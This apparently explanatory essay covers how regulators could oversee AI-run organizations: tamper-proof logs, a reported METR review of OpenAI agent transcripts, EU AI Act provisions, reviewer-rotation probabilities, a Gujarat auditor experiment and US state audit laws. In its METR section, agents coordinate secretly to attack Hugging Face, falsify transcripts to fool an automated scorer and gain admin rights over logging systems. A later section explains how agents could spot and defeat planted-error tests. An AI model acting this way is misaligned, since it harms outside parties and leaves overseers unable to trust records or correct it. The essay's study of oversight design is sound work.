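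These precautions are much cheaper to design in than to add later. At one plant, the builders left long cables between the sensors and the electronics unprotected from tampering, and someone later had to fit several hundred metres of protective conduit. Regulators of AI-run organizations may likewise find a gateway easier to install before thousands of agents depend on other routes.

For the lender, these rules imply a logging gateway that the regulator seals and updates, with a signing key the lender never holds. This inference from nuclear inspection has weak points. Nuclear material is physical, so a careful count can reveal a loss, but loan decisions leave no comparable quantity to count. Both documents are also nearly two decades old, and they describe requirements rather than how often the measures catch anyone.

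### The logs METR received from OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outsiders examine records of what its agents had done. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August.

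The test's designers meant the agents to work separately. But about 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that stored software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of this message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. The investigators could ask for more data but had no direct access to the systems that held it.

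The way OpenAI selected the transcripts affected how complete the data were. It first gave the investigators about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI searched for transcripts that referred to the message board and gave them 1,196, some of which they already had. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this, METR estimates that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it.

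This check resembles the one Dai and colleagues used, because the package server and the software that recorded the transcripts kept separate records. But OpenAI held both records. Hugging Face was the only outside party with its own record, and its report that it cut the agents off on 13 July agrees with the transcripts.

METR found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The agents made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one case an agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" as the result. The agents seem to have wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

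Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the package server. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the older messages but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had deposited a digest of the server's contents with an outsider each night, the investigators could have checked whether the messages from 8 to 13 July had changed. The digests wouldn't have revealed the messages that some agents exchanged elsewhere.

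The investigators couldn't read the 1,300 transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, in which the investigators found serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. METR didn't catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have caught a lie.

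Other limits came from the agreement with OpenAI. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work, or what happened after 13 July. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the credits. It acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators.

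Despite these limits, the investigators obtained much more than a summary from the company. They found direct evidence of falsified transcripts by reading the transcripts and the agents' messages about them. A second team could now test METR's conclusions with a reading tool from another developer, but it would need assurance that it had the same transcripts. A digest of the collection, deposited when METR finished, would provide that assurance. METR has also said a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

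### What European law provides

METR was at OpenAI by invitation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act partly does this, through separate rules on logs and on access to models.

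Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The EU has postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of certain regulated products.

Zhao points out that the article doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A log that the lender's own agents write could therefore satisfy it. Janssen adds that Article 14, on human oversight, may demand more in practice. If overseers can't tell from a log whether anyone was able to intervene, the log is no evidence that effective oversight was possible. He doesn't claim that the Act prescribes a particular format. Article 26 makes the organizations that use high-risk systems responsible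 for keeping logs, so the records normally stay with the organization under review.

The European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose AI models, which include the large models that most agents run on. Under Article 92 of the Act as adopted in 2024, it can do so to investigate systemic risks, or if the documents it has requested from the developer aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

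These powers would let an outsider run tests the developer hadn't chosen, without needing its invitation. But a test shows how a model behaves now. To learn what thousands of its copies did inside a company last July, the Commission would probably have to request the logs from the company, and it would need another record to check whether those logs were complete.

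## Combining rotation with independent checks

Suppose the regulator of the AI-run lender lets its reviewer write to any 50 borrowers a year. As in an auditor's confirmation procedure, the borrowers reply directly to her. Of the lender's 1,000 loans, 20 are false, meaning the file hides a problem the borrower could reveal. The regulator must decide whether replacing her each year would help.

### What 50 letters a year can find

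If she draws n of the N loans at random, any particular false loan escapes her with probability 1 − n/N. With D false loans, her chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^D.

With 50 letters, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the regulator orders a fresh draw in each of three years, the chance that all three rounds fail is 0.36^3, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one catch rises to about 95%. A single round would need about 139 letters to reach the same chance. The three rounds use 150 because a few borrowers get more than one letter.

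Catching one false loan gives her a reason to check every loan that the same agent handled. But any single false loan has only a 5% chance of appearing in a year's sample. With a sample of 50, the chance of discovery reaches 25%, the lower Argentine threshold for deterrence, when the lender has six false loans, and 50%, the upper threshold, when it has 14. Random letters therefore deter repeated concealment much better than they deter a single lie. If one loan is large enough to bankrupt the lender, she should write to that borrower every year.

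The 95% figure depends on two generous assumptions. The false loans have to stay on the books for all three years, since later rounds can't catch a scheme that ended after the first. Every letter also has to show whether the loan is false. If 14 of the 20 borrowers' systems just copy the lender's statement, the chance of catching a false loan falls to 26% in one round and 60% in three.

The formula doesn't depend on who does the review, so a permanent reviewer who was honest and drew a new sample every year would also reach 95%, or 96% if he skipped borrowers he had already checked. By the third year he would know the business better than any newcomer. If regulators could count on every reviewer to be honest and alert, they would have little reason to rotate them.

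### Reviewers who find a problem and keep quiet

Now suppose that each reviewer has a 30% chance of capture, and that a captured reviewer sends the letters but reports nothing. If one person does all three rounds, the chance that someone finds and reports a false loan is 0.7 × 95%, or 67%. If three people do one round each, each round has a 0.7 × 64%, or 45%, chance of producing a report. All three rounds fail 17% of the time, so the chance of at least one report is 83%.

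| Who reviews the lender for three years | 50 letters a year | Letters to all 1,000 borrowers each year |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who is certain to be honest | 95% | 100% |
| One reviewer with a 30% chance of capture | 67% | 70% |
| Three reviewers, each with a 30% chance of capture | 83% | 97% |

The right-hand column shows how the two remedies differ. With a lone reviewer, the chance of a report never exceeds 70%, however many letters are sent, because three times in ten she would not report what she found. Access lets reviewers learn the facts, while rotation makes it more likely that someone will report them. The GAO's recommendation on FDIC case managers concerned reporting, since the examiners there already had access. Rotation also takes time to help. After one year, the chance of a report is 45% with or without rotation.

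The 83% figure depends on one reviewer's capture not making the next one's more likely. If the lender hires and pays all three, they may all have the same reason to keep quiet. In the extreme case, where either all three give in or none does, the chance falls back to 67%, the same as without rotation.

If the lender chooses which borrowers receive letters, the chance of detecting false loans can fall to zero under both arrangements. The lender has 980 sound loans, enough to fill a sample of 50 each year for 19 years without including a false one. Every reply would then be genuine, so the false loans could go unnoticed even if every reviewer were honest.

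### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The 30% figure is invented, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how badly reviewers can behave when the organization under review hires them. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, so Gujarat already had a form of rotation.

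For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the factories, chosen at random, came under a new system. Each had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned by lottery, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. The median repeat visit was ten days after the audit.

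In the second year the fund also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat readings at some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. For particulates, a pollutant in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some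 auditors probably invented their readings.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% but didn't disappear. 39% of particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

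The factories also responded, cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator usually reserving closure notices and power cuts for extreme offenders, so honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

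Duflo and colleagues tested all the parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts need one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the work, and repeat visits would do less good if a factory could still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring him. They found some evidence on individual parts, but it doesn't come from the random assignment. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a repeat visit also became more accurate at their other factories, which were still under the old system, apparently because they thought a visit might follow there too.

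The experiment didn't isolate the effect of rotation. But false reporting was widespread under the old system even though it had a three-year limit, as the capture calculation predicts when every successor depends on the same client for work. A rotation rule does little if the organization under review picks the next reviewer.

The results may be weaker in other settings. Roughly three in ten factories filed no audit report in a given year, under either system. Two years may also be too short for the people who repeat the readings to start colluding with the auditors, a risk that Duflo and colleagues acknowledge. And pollution is unusually easy to measure twice. A second reviewer could similarly repeat a fifth of the letters to the lender's borrowers, and a second evaluator of an AI model could rerun a fifth of the tests on the same version, but a judgement about whether a safety plan is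 adequate can't be repeated as neatly.

Repeating a fifth of the letters would still leave a captured reviewer a fair chance of going undetected. The repeat would expose him 20% of the time if he hid one false loan and 49% of the time if he hid three.

### Drawing the sample and naming the successor

The regulator, or someone else with no stake in the result, should draw the sample only after the lender has deposited a digest of its loan list. That way, the lender can't drop an awkward loan unnoticed after the draw.

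A purely random draw ignores what the reviewer knows. She could instead choose 30 loans at random and another 20 because something about them looks odd, such as repeated renewals. The 30 random letters alone give her a 46% chance of catching a false loan. If the loans she picks are twice as likely as average to be false, all 50 letters together give her about a 76% chance, compared with 64% if all 50 were random. But agents that have learned what reviewers find odd may avoid it, and her 20 picks could then include no false loans. She would still have the 46% chance from the random letters.

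Two findings conflict on whether reviewers should know when they will be replaced. Argentine officers reported bad news when they could see a rotation coming, which is a reason to announce the date. But Indian officers took less care over loans that a successor would collect, so it may be better if nobody knows the date. A regulator could avoid a predictable final stretch by replacing reviewers at random, with a one-in-36 chance each month. The average term would still be three years, but the chance of being replaced within the next year would always be only 29%.

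The Argentine data suggest that a small monthly chance of rotation may be too weak. Officers there faced such a chance during the first two and a half years, and their ratings still became less informative. A known rotation date, combined with later checks on work from the final months before it, looks more promising, although nobody seems to have compared the two schemes directly.

The regulator can announce the date without naming the successor. A reviewer then knows that someone will check his work, while the lender has less time to study the successor's habits. In Gujarat's repeat visits, auditors similarly knew that the chance of a visit was 20%, but not which readings the colleges would repeat. However, a reviewer who is named late has less time to prepare.

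### What the newcomer reads first

A new reviewer who starts with her predecessor's file may miss what he missed. If he was captured, the file may also steer her away from the false loans.

Suppose each of the three reviewers skips any loan that a predecessor has marked as confirmed, so that nobody writes to the same borrower twice. A captured reviewer, with the lender's help, could mark all 20 false loans as confirmed, and no later reviewer would write to those borrowers. Under this rule, the chance that someone reports a false loan over three years falls from 83% to 59%, which is lower than the 67% with one permanent reviewer.

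The new overseer should draw her own sample from all the loans, collect the replies and write down a provisional view before she opens her predecessor's file. The regulator keeps a dated copy of that view. She then reads the file and explains each difference, which may reveal his error or hers. Nuclear inspectors follow a similar order when they get an operator's figure before showing him the instrument's reading.

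If her predecessor knew that a borrower was about to destroy documents, the new reviewer needs to know on her first day. The regulator could pass on his urgent warnings and a list of his unanswered questions, but hold back his conclusions. A captured reviewer would leave the most important questions off that list, so she should check the listed questions in addition to her full sample.

### Testing the reviewer and the agents with planted errors

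A regulator that receives no bad news about a lender can't easily tell whether the lender is sound or the reviewer isn't paying attention. The regulator can test the reviewer by planting an error and seeing whether she reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports the change. They regarded repeat measurements as a good substitute in Gujarat, because pollution already varied on its own.

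At the lender, the regulator could ask five cooperative borrowers to report balances that differ from the ledger, and make sure all five are in the sample. A reviewer who reports none of the differences either didn't read the replies or chose to keep quiet. The regulator would need to file a sealed list of the planted errors beforehand and correct the errors afterwards, so that no borrower suffers for helping.

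Planted errors test a reviewer's attention better than her honesty. The lender's agents may have a record of the false entries they made, so they could infer that any other apparent error was probably planted. With their help, a captured reviewer could report all five planted errors, keep quiet about the 20 false loans and earn an excellent score. Repeating her letters is a better test of honesty because it checks the lender's own entries rather than planted ones.

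The same method could test the agents that write the records. Suppose 20 borrowers agree to email the lender saying they have lost their largest customer, and the reviewer later checks their files for any sign of this. If five files show it, then about a quarter of such problems leave a trace, which is a direct estimate of the detection ceiling for that kind of problem. The estimate would be rough, because with only 20 tests the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. It would also be too high if the agents recognized the emails as a test and recorded them with unusual care.

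### What each change of reviewer loses

American banks have recently had many new examiners. The FDIC lost 20% of its staff in 2025, according to Bank Director, and 42% of bank leaders whose main regulator is the FDIC found their latest examiner inexperienced compared with previous years. Consultants advise banks to treat every examination as the examiner's first visit and to prepare introductory material on the bank's history, business plan and key people, along with an account of developments since the last examination.

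This advice is sensible for an honest bank and saves examiners time. But the more often a regulator rotates its reviewers, the more they depend on such introductions, and an AI-run lender could produce a polished one within minutes.

Lost knowledge can cancel most of the benefit of rotation. Suppose a reviewer is still learning the business in her first year at the lender, so she manages only 30 letters that year and 50 a year after that. Three reviewers serving one year each then have a 68% chance of reporting a false loan, compared with 65% for one permanent reviewer who still has a 30% chance of capture. This reduces rotation's advantage from 16 points to about three.

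Longer terms would help, and Duflo and colleagues suggest them for complex settings such as financial audits, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Another option is to replace one member of a three-person team each year, so that two people who know the lender always remain. Each newcomer could still draw her own sample and report directly to the regulator. Without that right, the two longer-serving members could talk her out of a finding, and the arrangement would protect reporting less than replacing the whole team would.

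### What Illinois and California require

Two American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and neither follows Gujarat's example. Illinois is the only state that requires such audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

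The developer selects and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment may not depend on the results. Even so, the developer hires an auditor each year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please it. Outsiders have raised a similar concern about the evaluators that AI companies have begun to embed voluntarily. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, does not require rotation or limit how many years an auditor may serve. It also does not provide for an outside body to assign auditors or repeat part of their work.

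The engrossed bill gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It doesn't mention interviews with staff or records from outside parties such as cloud providers. An auditor could receive everything the bill requires and still see only what the developer's employees and AI systems wrote. The bill protects certain employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to some people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor as a recipient of protected reports.

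The developer may also make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. This protects trade secrets but makes changing auditors harder, because the departing auditor may have little to hand over. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys the model and for five years afterward. A new auditor would probably have to get that report from the developer. If her predecessor had kept cryptographic digests of the report and of the documents he saw, she could check that she was reading the same ones.

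As of July, California did not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In September, its governor signed two bills regulating those who do such work. SB 813 sets out how outside verification organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, CIO Dive reports. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

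AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work or having interests that would impair their independence. They may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have kept auditors from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the final law forbids this only during the audit. The law does not require rotation and gives auditors no right of access. Accountants can satisfy several of its requirements by following their profession's standards.

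Two provisions of AB 1405 could still help a successor. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, so a later reviewer could in principle check what an earlier one saw, though the law gives the later reviewer no right to those documents. Each audit report must also describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. For example, if a developer refused to let an auditor contact its cloud provider, the report should disclose the refusal if it mattered to the audit. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer, so the state may not learn of the refusal unless another law requires disclosure or someone files a complaint.
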